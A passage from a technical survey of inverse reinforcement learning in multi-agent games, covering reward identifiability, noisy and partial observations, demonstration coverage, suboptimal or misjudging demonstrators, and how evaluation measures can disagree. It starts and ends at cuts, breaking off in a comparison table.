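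Ren and Kamgarpour's simulation is more informative about the size of the change in cost. They added errors to both the costs and the dynamics of three cars at a junction and ran the test with 30 random draws. The median change in cost grew in proportion to ε up to 0.075 and faster after that. At an ε of 0.1, the cars' paths no longer resembled the original ones. The costs were summed over all three cars, so a loss for one car could cancel a gain for another. They also report proportional growth in an experiment with three small wheeled robots.

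### Continuous states and actions

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so an analyst can't list a reward for each one. Researchers who study inverse dynamic games usually assume that each player's cost is a weighted sum of a few terms, such as distance from a goal and closeness to other cars, and estimate the weights.

Suppose two people walk along a wide path. The first likes to keep to the left edge but also wants to be near the second. Her cost is

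w x₁² + (x₁ − x₂)²,

where x₁ and x₂ are the walkers' distances from the edge in metres and w is unknown. She walks 2 metres from the edge while her companion walks 6 metres from it. If this is her best position, the derivative of her cost with respect to x₁ must be zero. This gives 2w − 4 = 0, so w = 2.

When a perfectly rational agent chooses among a few discrete actions, its choice gives the analyst only inequalities about its rewards. The walker's choice of position gives an equation, because a small step in either direction must not lower her cost. A bid in the first-price auction allowed the same inference. If the walker's cost had a second unknown weight, the analyst would need to observe her again with her companion at a different distance from the edge.

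In a longer interaction, the derivative of each player's total cost with respect to each of their own actions must be zero, given the dynamics and what the other players do. These equations are part of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at any smooth equilibrium. They rule out only improvements from small changes in a player's actions, so two pedestrians who pass on the left may satisfy them even though both would prefer to pass on the right.

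The analyst also has to decide whether the players react to one another during the interaction. Peters and colleagues assume an open-loop equilibrium, in which each player chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance and treats the others' sequences as fixed. Ren and Kamgarpour assume a feedback equilibrium, in which each player's policy responds to the current state. A driver who knows that others will brake can cut in more sharply without getting too close. An analyst who assumed an open-loop equilibrium would tend to underestimate how much this driver cares about keeping a safe distance.

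#### Local approximations for noisy agents

Noisy agents pose a further problem. The probability of an action depends on the values of all the alternatives, and with continuous actions this requires an integral that usually has no formula. Muench and colleagues avoid this by approximating the game near the recorded behaviour:

1. Around each recorded trajectory, they replace the rewards with quadratic functions and the dynamics with linear ones.
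2. Working back from the last step, they compute both agents' policies. Under these approximations, each agent's actions follow a normal distribution, whose mean and spread have exact formulas.
3. They adjust the reward weights to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeat.

The method was tested on two simulated agents that walk towards a shared goal. Each agent's reward penalised distance from the goal, effort and the square of the sum of the two agents' movements. The last penalty is smallest when the agents move in opposite directions, so each agent's best action depends on the other's. The method recovered all six weights from 2,000 runs, to the one decimal place reported. The table also shows the results of a single-agent method that treated the other agent as an obstacle on a fixed path.

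| Penalty on | Agent 1: true weight | Agent 1: other's path fixed | Agent 2: true weight | Agent 2: other's path fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Effort | 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Sum of movements | 2.5 | 1.95 | 3.0 | 2.05 |

The single-agent estimates are between 61% and 78% of the true weights. Because the percentages differ, multiplying all the estimates by the same number can't correct the errors. This result is compatible with the reduction of Fu and colleagues, which fixes the other agent's policy rather than its path. An agent with a fixed policy still reacts, and nobody knows its random deviations in advance. Muench and colleagues' own method also treats the other agent as part of the environment in this sense.

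They also applied their method to runs in which a central controller coordinated both agents perfectly. The controller could let one agent make a large movement and have the other cancel it out, so the agents' actions varied 1.9 times as much as those of independent agents. Because the method assumes that agents choose independently, it treated the extra variation as a sign of weaker preferences and estimated weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6 instead of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0.

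In these tests the rewards were quadratic and the dynamics linear, so the approximation was exact. The method's own model also generated the data from which the six weights were recovered. In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian with a more complicated reward, the approximation underestimated how much the car's behaviour varied. Muench and colleagues compared only the predicted behaviour there and did not test whether the weights could be recovered.

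#### What an exact policy leaves open

Ren and Kamgarpour's junction model is also linear and quadratic, but they let every weight change at every step. For each player and step, their 2025 method has to find a matrix of costs for the state, a list of linear costs and the costs of the player's actions. In their three-player example, these are 13 numbers that have to satisfy only four equations, so many sets of costs fit even if the analyst knows the policies and dynamics perfectly. In 100 random games of this kind, the recovered costs reproduced the players' behaviour almost exactly, but costs far from the true ones could do the same.

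Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, treat a continuous-time version. They estimate the policies, then the costs, and then how strongly random disturbances affect the system. They also report success as a close match between the resulting trajectories and the observed ones.

Physical limits and traffic rules add another ambiguity. Suppose a car stops exactly at a line 4 metres ahead that it must not cross. The driver may have wanted to stop there or to go 10 metres. If the driver minimises (x − g)², where x is the stopping point and g the desired one, any g of 4 or more explains the stop. Ren and Kamgarpour (2026) try to separate goals from constraints by calculating a multiplier, which measures how strongly a constraint keeps a player from what it wants. Here the multiplier is 2(g − 4), which is 0 for a driver who wanted to stop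 at the line and 12 for one who wanted to go 10 metres.

The paper acknowledges that several multipliers may fit the same behaviour. When a constraint is binding, any non-negative multiplier fits if the analyst adjusts the goal to match. The paper's method reproduced the behaviour in another 100 random games, but this doesn't show that it divided the explanation correctly between goals and constraints. If a driver stops at a line, for example, watching the same driver on a road without the line would show where the driver wanted to stop.

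### Partial observation

Analysts of real traffic rely on sensors, which are imprecise and may not measure everything. Many methods for inverse dynamic games, called residual methods, insert the measured trajectory into the KKT conditions and choose the weights that come closest to satisfying them. These methods need the players' actions as well as their positions, and estimating actions from positions greatly amplifies noise. If a camera records a car's position ten times a second with a typical error of 10 centimetres, the acceleration calculated from three successive positions has a typical error of about 24 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration due to gravity.

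Even without this amplification, residual methods can give the wrong answer however much data there is. Suppose the analyst measures the first walker's position many times with a typical error of 1 metre, and knows her companion's position exactly. A residual method finds the w that minimises the average square of w x₁ + (x₁ − 6), using the measured positions for x₁. Its estimate converges to 1.4 instead of the true value, 2. The estimate is biased because the method treats each measurement as a position she chose.

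Peters and colleagues estimate the trajectory and the weights together. They look for the weights θ, states x and actions u that make the measurements y most probable:

maximise p(y | x, u), subject to (x, u) being an equilibrium under θ.

This gives the correct answer for the walker. The equilibrium condition requires her true position to be 6/(1 + w), and the position that best fits the measurements is their average, 2, so w is 2. The equilibrium condition can also fill in quantities that the sensors don't measure, because a car's speed must be consistent with its positions and its driver's goals.

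The joint problem is harder to solve because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown states and can have several local solutions. Peters and colleagues therefore start with the physically possible trajectory that best fits the measurements, then impose the equilibrium conditions. They also require each player's weights to sum to 1, which rules out a cost function that is zero everywhere.

The joint method and a residual method were tested on two simulated cars that had to avoid each other. Each driver's reward had five weights, for distance from the goal, closeness to the other car, speed, turning and acceleration. There were 40 sets of measurements at each of 22 noise levels, and each estimate used a single 25-second encounter. In one version the sensors measured the full state, and in the other they measured position and heading but not speed. The residual method was given the same cleaned-up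 trajectory that the joint method starts from.

Without noise, both methods recovered the true weights. As the noise increased, the residual method's errors grew quickly, especially when it had no speed measurements, while the joint method's grew slowly. Sometimes the residual method returned weights for which Peters and colleagues could not compute an equilibrium.

| Measurements | Residual method: no usable equilibrium | Joint method: no usable equilibrium |
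|---|---|---|
| Position, heading and speed | 104 of 880 (12%) | 0 of 880 |
| Position and heading | 218 of 880 (25%) | 0 of 880 |

The test is strong evidence for estimating the trajectory and the weights together when the model is right. The joint method was given the dynamics, the five cost terms and the type of measurement noise, and the simulated drivers followed an open-loop equilibrium, as the method assumes. It might not have these advantages in practice. If the drivers had not followed that equilibrium, the method would have filled in the missing speeds with values from the wrong model.

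The choice of error measure mattered in a second test, with five cars on a motorway. Hiding the speeds hardly changed the residual method's error in the weights, but it made the predicted trajectories much worse. Peters and colleagues explain that some weights affect the cars' paths more than others, so two estimates with the same average error can lead to very different predictions.

A sensor may also lose sight of an agent completely, as when a lorry hides a car. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) allows for missing observations in its definition of the inverse problem. The joint method can in principle handle them by leaving the hidden steps out of p(y | x, u) and using the equilibrium to infer what happened. But if two cars are visible only before and after they pass each other, those observations may reveal little about how much distance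 the drivers like to keep. Peters and colleagues hid the cars' speeds throughout but never a whole car, so they didn't test how much occlusion the method can tolerate.

The agents may also have incomplete information about one another's goals. For example, a driver may give way to a harmless motorist because the driver wrongly believes the motorist is reckless. An analyst who assumes that everyone knows everyone else's goals would attribute this caution to the driver's own preferences. The level-2 approach addresses this problem by also inferring what each agent believes about the others' goals.

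### The form of the reward

In Peters and colleagues' test, the two cars could be in infinitely many states, and one noiseless 25-second encounter was enough to recover the weights in the drivers' cost functions. The hunters' game has one state and four payoffs per player, but a million observations of (Stag, Stag) leave two of each player's payoffs unconstrained. The difference lies mainly in which rewards the analyst considers. The drivers' costs have five terms of known form, and each moment of the encounter adds equations for the same few weights. The list of terms also excludes a constant reward, most forms of potential shaping and most bonuses that depend only on what the other player does.

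Even in the same environment, the number of unknowns depends heavily on whether the costs can change over time. In Ren and Kamgarpour's three-player example, each player has 13 unknown costs per step, so 20 steps involve 260 unknowns and only 80 equations. If the analyst knew that the costs stayed the same, the same 80 equations would have to determine just 13 numbers. Some of the equations might repeat information, and the scale of the costs would still be unknown, but far fewer alternatives would fit. Ren and Kamgarpour let the costs vary because a driver, for example, may care more about collisions when another car is close.

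A short list of terms also makes computation easier. According to *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025), the amount of computation required often limits Bayesian methods, which calculate a probability for every possible set of weights. One method that needed less computation could still infer only a few quantities, such as where someone is heading.

However, the analyst must choose the right terms. Suppose the first walker doesn't care about the edge of the path and stays 2 metres from it only because a long puddle, too wide to step across, covers the ground between 2 and 5 metres from the edge. An analyst who hasn't included puddles will still find that w is 2, and the model will fit perfectly. But if her companion moves to 10 metres from the edge, the model predicts that she will walk in the puddle, at 10/3, or about 3.3, metres.

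Assumptions that look technical can also limit which rewards can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends only on the state it reaches. If a mouse can reach a feeder by walking or by jumping, and the recorded state afterwards is the same, their model can't represent a dislike of jumping. They point out that including the animal's last action in the state solves this problem.

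With a neural network, the analyst doesn't have to choose the terms of the reward function, but the network can bring back the ambiguities that a short list of terms excludes. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) gives the example of zero payoffs, which are always a solution if payoffs are unrestricted.

This matters less if the aim is to produce good behaviour. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) uses a neural network to represent a cost function that all the agents share, and trains it by calculating how changes in the network would change the equilibrium. In a test of navigation among people, the learned policy performed about as well as the one that generated the data, and better than a policy that ignored the interaction. The test compared behaviour, so the network's costs could still differ from the true ones.

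*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, keeping separate cost terms but using features of the surrounding scene to model how they relate to one another. A driver's concern for distance could then depend on the type of road, and the analyst could still see what each term represents. Known structure of this kind also let the valuations recovered in Fu and colleagues' auctions do better against new rivals than a neural-network reward.

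## How the quality of demonstrations affects recovery

Knowing the form of a reward helps only if the demonstrations contain the evidence needed to fill it in. A thousand hours of motorway driving say little about how a driver weighs speed against safety at a roundabout. The quality of demonstrations has four parts:

- Amount is the number of recorded steps.
- Coverage is how much of the space of states and joint actions the demonstrations visit.
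- Optimality is how close each agent comes to its best response to the others.
- Agreement with the assumed model is how well the analyst's account of the agents' choices, such as their noise and their expectations of one another, describes what they really do.

Better play can make demonstrations less varied, because agents that make fewer mistakes try fewer actions and reach fewer states. Recording the same agents for longer reduces random error in the estimates, but it can't add states the agents never reach or correct a wrong model.

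### Agents that rarely make mistakes

Suppose an analyst knows a hunter's noise parameter and wants to measure how much better one animal is than the other, on average, when the hunter plays with their usual partner. The analyst can estimate this difference by multiplying the noise parameter by the log odds of the hunter's choices. The estimate's accuracy depends on how often the hunter picks the worse animal. The table gives the approximate number of rounds needed for a standard error of 10%.

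| How often the hunter picks the worse animal | Rounds needed | Worse choices among them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 440 | 110 |
| 8% | 230 | 18 |
| 1% | 480 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2,100 | 2 |

The most informative hunter makes the worse choice about 8% of the time. A more careless hunter pays too little attention to the payoffs, and a more careful one gives the analyst too few worse choices to count. In the last row, the analyst still has a 12% chance of seeing no worse choice, which makes the estimate infinite.

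A careful partner, who rarely hunts Hare, also makes player 1's payoffs in the rounds when the partner does hunt Hare harder to recover, because those payoffs affect player 1's behaviour only in proportion to how often such rounds occur. Suppose the analyst's estimate of player 1's average payoff for Stag is wrong by 0.1, and the analyst attributes the whole error to rounds in which the partner hunts Hare. The estimated payoff for Stag in those rounds is then wrong by 1 if the partner hunts Hare 10% of the time, and by 10 if the partner does so 1% of the time.

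Freihaut and Ramponi's sample bound for noisy play contains the factor 1/Δ_min⁴, where Δ_min is the smallest probability of any action. If Δ_min falls from 0.1 to 0.01, this factor rises from 10,000 to 100 million. For two agents with five actions each, ten states, a γ of 0.9 and a tolerated gap of 1, the bound rises from about 20 billion samples to 200 trillion, ignoring constants.

The true requirement probably grows more slowly. The fourth power arises because the error bound for a single payoff R(s, a, b) divides by both the true probability ν of the partner's action b and its estimate ν̂, and the number of samples grows with the square of the error. But one division is enough. If Y = νR is the part of player 1's average reward that comes from b, and Ŷ = ν̂R̂ is its estimate, then

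R − R̂ = [(Y − Ŷ) + (ν̂ − ν)R] / ν̂,

and R is bounded. Dividing once accounts for a hundredfold increase in samples when the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, not a ten-thousandfold one. (Errors in the logarithm of player 1's own rare choices add to this.) An analyst who needs only the average advantage does better still. In the hunters' case, going from 10% worse choices to 1% only doubles the number of rounds.

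### States the demonstrators never visit

With enough data, an observer can measure rare actions, but not behaviour in a state that never appears in the demonstrations. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies how such missing states affect a learner that copies the demonstrators' policies rather than recovering their rewards. Its example is a routing app that recommends a road to each driver, where a new version of the app learns from an old version's recommendations.

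There are two ways to measure the new app's success. The value gap is how much worse off any driver is under the new app than under the old one, if everyone obeys. An app's regret is the most any driver could gain by disobeying it while the others obey, and the regret gap is the new app's regret minus the old one's. Regret plays the same role for recommendations as the Nash gap does for independent policies.

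The gain from a deviation φ under the new app is the sum of three terms:

1. the deviating driver's value under the new app minus the same driver's value under the old app, with the same deviation φ;
2. the gain from φ under the old app;
3. the driver's value under the old app minus the value under the new one, when everyone obeys.

Good imitation makes the third term small. The second term is a property of the old app. The first term depends on what each app recommends after someone has disobeyed, when that person may be somewhere the old app never sent anyone.

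Tang and colleagues prove that the first term can be as large as the game allows. In their example, two agents share rewards for H steps. The demonstrator recommends action 1 to both at the start, and they follow a path with no reward. If agent 1 takes action 2 instead, the pair reaches a junction that the demonstrations never show. There the demonstrator would recommend action 3 to both, and neither agent could gain by disobeying. The learner, which has no data about the junction, recommends action 1 to both. Agent 1 can then take action 2 again and reach a path with a reward of 1 per step. The learner copies the demonstrator perfectly in every state the demonstrations visit, yet its regret is H − 2, while the demonstrator's is zero.

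The deviation in this example proves that the learner's recommendations are not an equilibrium, but it makes both agents better off because they share their rewards. In a zero-sum game, the same kind of gap would let one player exploit the other.

#### Bounds when every state appears

Copying can work if the demonstrators visit every state with probability at least β. Tang and colleagues analyse two methods under this assumption. Joint behaviour cloning estimates the demonstrators' joint actions in each state. Joint inverse reinforcement learning repeatedly searches for the reward that best separates the demonstrators from the learner, then trains the learner on it. This second method outputs a policy and uses the rewards only for training.

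| Method | Value gap, at most of order | Regret gap, at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Joint behaviour cloning | εH² | εuH/β |
| Joint inverse reinforcement learning | εH | εuH/β |

Here ε is the imitation error and u is the most the demonstrator can lose by deviating for a single step. With 20 steps and an ε of 0.01, the bounds on the value gap are 4 for cloning and 0.2 for inverse reinforcement learning, ignoring constant factors, so training in the environment helps a great deal when everyone obeys. But the two methods have the same bound on the regret gap. If u is 5 and the rarest state has a probability β of 0.001, that bound is 1,000, although no two total rewards in this game can differ by more than 40. Tang and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so a better analysis of the same methods can't remove the 1/β factor in general.

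MALICE gives more weight to recorded states that deviating agents would visit often. Its regret gap is at most of order εuH, with no factor of 1/β. However, ε here is the error after reweighting, and the weights can be as large as 1/β, so making this error small may still take a very large dataset. MALICE also loops over every possible deviation. An agent with three actions and ten states has 3³⁰ (about 200 trillion) deterministic deviations, because it can respond differently to each recommendation in each state.

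#### Does an explicit reward avoid the problem?

An agent that knew the true rewards could plan in the unvisited junction without knowing what the demonstrator does there, so the theorem of Tang and colleagues does not prove that reward recovery fails. But the demonstrations must first determine those rewards. The feasible reward set is defined by inequalities for every state, and those for the junction depend on the demonstrators' policies there. If the junction is missing from the data, its inequalities cannot be written down. Only an assumption that links the junction to other states, such as a short list of reward terms, can replace them.

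Freihaut and Ramponi point out that noisy agents provide coverage automatically, since they take every action with positive probability. This is true of states that some sequence of actions can reach, but the probability of reaching them may be tiny. If it takes three independent mistakes to reach a state, each with a probability of 1%, the state appears in about one run in a million.

### How much coverage is enough

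Requiring every state to appear in the demonstrations is stricter than necessary, because many states don't matter to anyone who might deviate. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) look for a weaker condition in two-player zero-sum games, again studying policies rather than rewards. They assume that the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium and that the learner estimates each player's policy from the observed frequencies, choosing actions at random in states that never appear.

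The paper's measure divides how often a state occurs when one player switches to a best response against the other's policy by how often it occurs in the demonstrations. If a best response leads to some state half the time but that state occurs only 1% of the time in the demonstrations, the ratio is 50. The concentrability coefficient C is the sum of the two players' largest ratios. The number of demonstrations that the paper's bound requires grows with the square of C, so a C of 50 requires 100 times as many as a C of 5.

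C is infinite when a best response leads to a state that never appears in the demonstrations. This can happen when a player has two equally good replies and the demonstrations show only one of them. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm limited to a fixed dataset, there is then a game in which the learned policies have a Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. (Their Nash gap adds the two players' possible gains.) This holds even with unlimited data and known dynamics. The learner can't use the dynamics to steer back to familiar states, as it could in the example of Tang and colleagues.

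Demonstrations can be insufficient even when they cover every state that a best response to the demonstrators can reach. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a three-state game that works like an encounter between a guard and a thief. The thief can walk away or enter a building, where the two play a version of matching pennies in which the guard picks a room to search and the thief picks a room to rob. A competent guard wins the matching-pennies game on average, so the thief always walks away, and the demonstrations never show what the guard does inside.

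A new guard trained on the recordings doesn't learn how to divide its time between the rooms, so a thief can profit by entering, which would have been a mistake against the original guard. The data must cover the states that a best response to any policy can reach, not just best responses to the demonstrators, because the learner's errors create new best responses. Freihaut and colleagues call the corresponding coefficient C_max. When it is infinite, the Nash gap is at least (H − 1)/60 in some game, for any method with a fixed dataset. The constant is small, but the gap grows in proportion to the length of the game, H.

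They also prove that any such method needs on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations in the worst case, where ε is the tolerated gap. Behaviour cloning needs at most C_max²/ε², up to factors that depend on the size of the game. So no such method can improve on cloning's dependence on ε, but one might improve on its dependence on C_max.

The guard's recordings are just as uninformative about rewards. The thief's absence implies that entering is not worthwhile given how the guard would search, but the recordings show neither how the guard would search nor what each room contains. An analyst who knew the contents could compute the guard's equilibrium policy without having seen it.

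Two papers from 2026 extend the work on policies. *Matching Multiple Experts* shows that exactly matching the demonstrators' frequencies gives a useful guarantee on the Nash gap only if the demonstrators visit every state and the learner matches the frequencies of state-action pairs, not just of states. It suggests adding suboptimal trajectories to the data to show what happens after a deviation. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* moves from games whose states are listed separately to linear function approximation, which describes states by features.

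| Work | Concerns | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Policies | Every state, for a fixed dataset |
| Freihaut and colleagues, *Learning Equilibria from Data* | Policies | States that best responses to the learned policies reach |
| Freihaut and colleagues, *Rate optimal learning* | Policies | States that a best response to any policy reaches |
| *Matching Multiple Experts* | Policies | Every state, with frequencies of states and actions matched together |
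| Freihaut and Ramponi | Rewards | Every action with a minimum probability, plus samples of the dynamics from a simulator |

#### Asking the demonstrators

If the demonstrators can answer questions, the learner can ask what they would do in states missing from the recordings. Tang and colleagues' BLADES algorithm tries out deviations, records the states they lead to and asks the demonstrator for a recommendation in each. It needs no assumption about coverage but, like MALICE, it loops over every deviation.

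Three later algorithms avoid that loop:

- MAIL-BRO uses a subroutine that returns a best response to the learner's current policy, and asks about the states this response leads to. Halving the tolerated Nash gap multiplies the number of questions in its bound by 16.
- MURMAIL needs no such subroutine. It trains an opponent to seek out states where the learner's policy differs most from the demonstrator's, and asks about those. Halving the gap multiplies the number of questions by 256.
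- MAIL-WARM first explores the game without any rewards, to find out how to reach each state, and only then learns from the demonstrators' answers. Halving the gap multiplies the number of questions by 4, the best possible rate.

Querying the expert doesn't always take less data than copying demonstrations. In a game with 20 steps, ten states and five actions per player, the data bounds for MAIL-WARM, which queries the expert, and behaviour cloning are equal when C_max is about 4,500. Below that value, behaviour cloning has the lower bound. Both are upper bounds and the comparison ignores constants, so the crossover point is only a rough guide.

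These algorithms return policies, and their theorems guarantee nothing about rewards. But the same answers would also constrain the rewards in states missing from the recordings. For example, if a guard said how it would divide its time between the rooms, its answer would reveal something about what they contain. Analysts can put such questions to people and to programs they can run, but not to the mice in Zhang and colleagues' recordings.

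### Demonstrators who fall short of optimal

A player's mistakes can help an analyst bound the rewards, even without a model of how the mistakes arise. Suppose player 1's partner always chooses Stag, and player 1 chooses Hare 10% of the time. Let d_S be how much more player 1 earns from Stag than from Hare with this partner. Player 1 then loses an average of 0.1 d_S per round. If the analyst knows that this average loss is at most 0.5, d_S can be at most 5. If player 1 had always chosen Stag, the analyst could have concluded only that d_S is not negative.

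Kim and colleagues keep only the rewards under which each demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than a declared limit. Their theorems are for a single agent, so they don't cover games. They cite earlier work by Poiani and colleagues (2024), in which suboptimal demonstrators shrink the feasible reward set but an optimal demonstrator must also be present. Kim and colleagues remove that requirement.

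A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if its declared limit is below α/|Z|, where Z is the set of state–action pairs already in the data and α is the share of the demonstrator's time spent outside Z. For example, if the data contain 500 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 20% of its time on other pairs, a limit below 0.0004 is enough. This threshold is small because rewards here are non-negative and sum to 1 over all pairs, so typical rewards are also tiny. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

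Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees on how well the remaining rewards fit the behaviour of an unobserved optimal agent. The first requires some weighted average of the demonstrators to be close to optimal behaviour. The second allows every demonstrator to be poor, but each seriously wrong reward must be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. The limits must also be nearly exact, because a loose limit rules out few rewards.

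The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. A demonstrator that doesn't know a portal walks as if it weren't there. Each demonstrator supplied 100 runs of 40 steps. In one test, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the demonstrators became steadily better. In another, each knew only one portal, so all of them were poor but together they covered every portal. The table shows how far behaviour that is optimal for the recovered reward falls short of the best possible, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better. The comparison method is maximum entropy, which fits a noisy-choice model to all the data.

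| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving demonstrators | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Improving demonstrators | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more informative because all their demonstrators were poor. Maximum entropy treats frequent behaviour as a sign of high reward, so adding demonstrators hardly helped when most of them ignored any given portal. The feasible-set method could use the one demonstrator that knew that portal.

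A constant reward would score zero on this measure, the best possible result. Kim and colleagues guard against this by choosing, from the remaining rewards, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy. Their second experiment doesn't have this weakness. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made incorrect calls to the others. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score responses, and counted how often it preferred a correct response to one with at most one error. A constant score would achieve 50%. The feasible-set method's accuracy rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five, while maximum entropy averaged 32%.

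The method relies on the declared limits, which an analyst rarely knows. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. In a game, the limits would apply to each agent's loss given what its partners do. For fixed partners, this is still a linear condition on the reward, but observing only those partners still leaves gaps in what can be recovered about the reward.

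### Demonstrators who misjudge one another

Agents in a game can also make mistakes because they mispredict what other agents will do. These mispredictions may help or hinder an analyst trying to recover the agents' rewards, depending on whether the analyst knows about them.

Suppose player 1 has a noise of 1 and a partner who hunts Stag 94% of the time. Player 1 pessimistically acts as if the figure were 70%, so it expects an advantage of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8 from Stag and chooses it 86% of the time. The analyst knows that d_S is 3 and wants to find d_H, Hare's advantage when the partner hunts Hare.

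An analyst who assumes that player 1 has correct expectations solves 0.94 × 3 − 0.06 d_H = 1.8 and estimates d_H at 17 instead of 1. An analyst who knows that player 1 is pessimistic solves 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 d_H = 1.8 and gets exactly 1. This second estimate is also less sensitive to error than it would be if player 1 were realistic. An error of 0.1 in the log odds changes the estimate of d_H by 0.33 for the pessimist but by 1.7 for a realist, because a realist gives little weight to the partner's rare hare hunts.

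#### Limited depth of reasoning

Level-k models describe agents that reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 agent responds to a level-0 partner, a level-2 agent to a level-1 partner, and so on. When the responses are noisy, the model is called quantal level-k. With a noise of 1, level-1 hunters expect their partner to choose Stag half the time, so they expect an advantage of 1 from Stag and choose it 73% of the time. Level-2 hunters choose it 87% of the time and level-3 hunters 92%, approaching the 94% of the quantal response equilibrium.

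If two level-1 hunters produce the data but the analyst assumes they are in equilibrium, the analyst's equation is 0.73 d_S − 0.27 d_H = 1. Even with the correct value of 1 for d_H, the analyst gets d_S = 1.7 instead of 3, mistaking the hunters' shallow reasoning for a weak preference for stags.

One remedy is to infer each agent's depth of reasoning, or level, along with the rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Tian and colleagues (2021) that does this. It has to solve a planning problem for each level, because a level-2 policy depends on the level-1 policy, and it is limited in handling continuous states and actions. Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm doesn't infer levels, because it assumes that agents predict one another correctly.

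Behaviour in a single situation may not be enough to distinguish the effect of agents' depth of reasoning from that of their rewards. Level-1 hunters with a d_S of 3 and equilibrium hunters with a d_S of 1.7 both choose Stag 73% of the time. Their behaviour would differ if they knew for certain that their partner would hunt Stag, because the level-1 hunters would then choose Stag 95% of the time and the equilibrium hunters 85%.

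#### Demonstrators who are still learning

Hunters who begin as level-1 reasoners may revise their expectations as they gain experience. Suppose they expect their partner to hunt Stag 50% of the time in the first half of the recordings and 90% in the second. They choose Stag 73% of the time in the first half and 93% in the second. An analyst who pools the rounds sees an average of 83%. If the analyst assumes an equilibrium and uses the correct d_H, the estimate of d_S is 2.1, again too low.

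Discarding the early rounds reduces this error, but it also throws away evidence. An analyst who knows what the hunters expected in each half has two equations:

0.5 d_S − 0.5 d_H = 1, and

0.9 d_S − 0.1 d_H = 2.6.

Together they give the true values of 3 and 1. Changes in expectations help identify the rewards just as changes of partner do, so learning agents can reveal more than agents whose behaviour has settled. But the analyst has to know what the hunters expect. If the hunters learn by counting their partner's past choices, the analyst can compute their expectations from the recordings, except for their initial guess. If they learn in some other way, the analyst needs a model of how they learn, and a wrong model will distort the recovered rewards.

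### Several equilibria in one dataset

A dataset may also combine records from groups that have settled on different equilibria. In the zero-sum games that Freihaut and colleagues study, this does no harm, because policies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired, and the combined records cover more states. *Learning Equilibria from Data* tests this on the game from its impossibility proof, which has two pure equilibria, and varies C by combining them in different proportions. When C was infinite, behaviour cloning failed and MURMAIL, which queries the expert, succeeded. When C was finite, cloning worked and could need less data than MURMAIL.

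In general-sum games, combining demonstrations from different equilibria can make reward inference fail. Suppose half the recorded pairs always hunt stag together and the other half always hunt hare together. If the analyst ignores which pair each round came from, every hunter seems to hunt stag half the time. Two agents that independently copy this behaviour will choose different actions in half of all rounds. Each will earn 1 on average, but could earn 1.5 by always hunting stag.

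The inferred rewards are wrong too. An analyst who takes the pooled choices for a mixed Nash equilibrium must conclude that the hunters are indifferent between the animals. If a share p of the pairs hunt stags, this implies

d_S/d_H = (1 − p)/p.

With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the estimated ratio is 1, although the true ratio is 3. If 90% of the pairs hunt stags, the estimate falls to 1/9. The more stag hunters the analyst records, the less valuable stags appear to be. The estimate depends only on which pairs the analyst recorded, not on the payoffs.

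The analyst can check for the mixture by looking at how often partners choose the same animal. In these data they always do, whereas independent hunters with the same choice frequencies would match only half the time. If each pair appears in many rounds, the analyst can separate the records by pair and correctly learn that neither d_S nor d_H is negative. If each pair appears only once, the same pattern could come from settled pairs or from strangers who coordinate through a signal that the recordings omit.

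## What direct comparisons between methods show

An analyst who mistakes a mixture of settled pairs for a single equilibrium recovers the wrong rewards, but a test reveals the mistake only if it scores the rewards in a suitable way. Researchers usually compare methods in simulated games, where they know the true rewards. Besides the Nash gap, they use four main measures:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the recovered and the true reward.
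- Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the two rewards is to a straight line.
- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of their ranks, so it depends only on how each reward orders the outcomes.
- Return is the total true reward that agents collect when they follow the learned policies.

### How the measures can disagree

In the hunters' game, the true reward is 3 when both hunt Stag, 1 when both hunt Hare and 0 otherwise. The table scores four candidate rewards, weighting the four outcomes equally. Each candidate's Nash gap is the largest gap among its pure equilibria. The last two columns show what a hunter earns by planning with the candidate when the partner hunts Stag 40% or 10% of the time. A hunter could earn at most 1.2 with the first partner and 0.9 with the second.

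| Candidate reward | MSE | Pearson | Spearman | Nash gap | Earnings, 40% partner | Earnings, 10% partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the true reward | 202.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Both Stag lowered to 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
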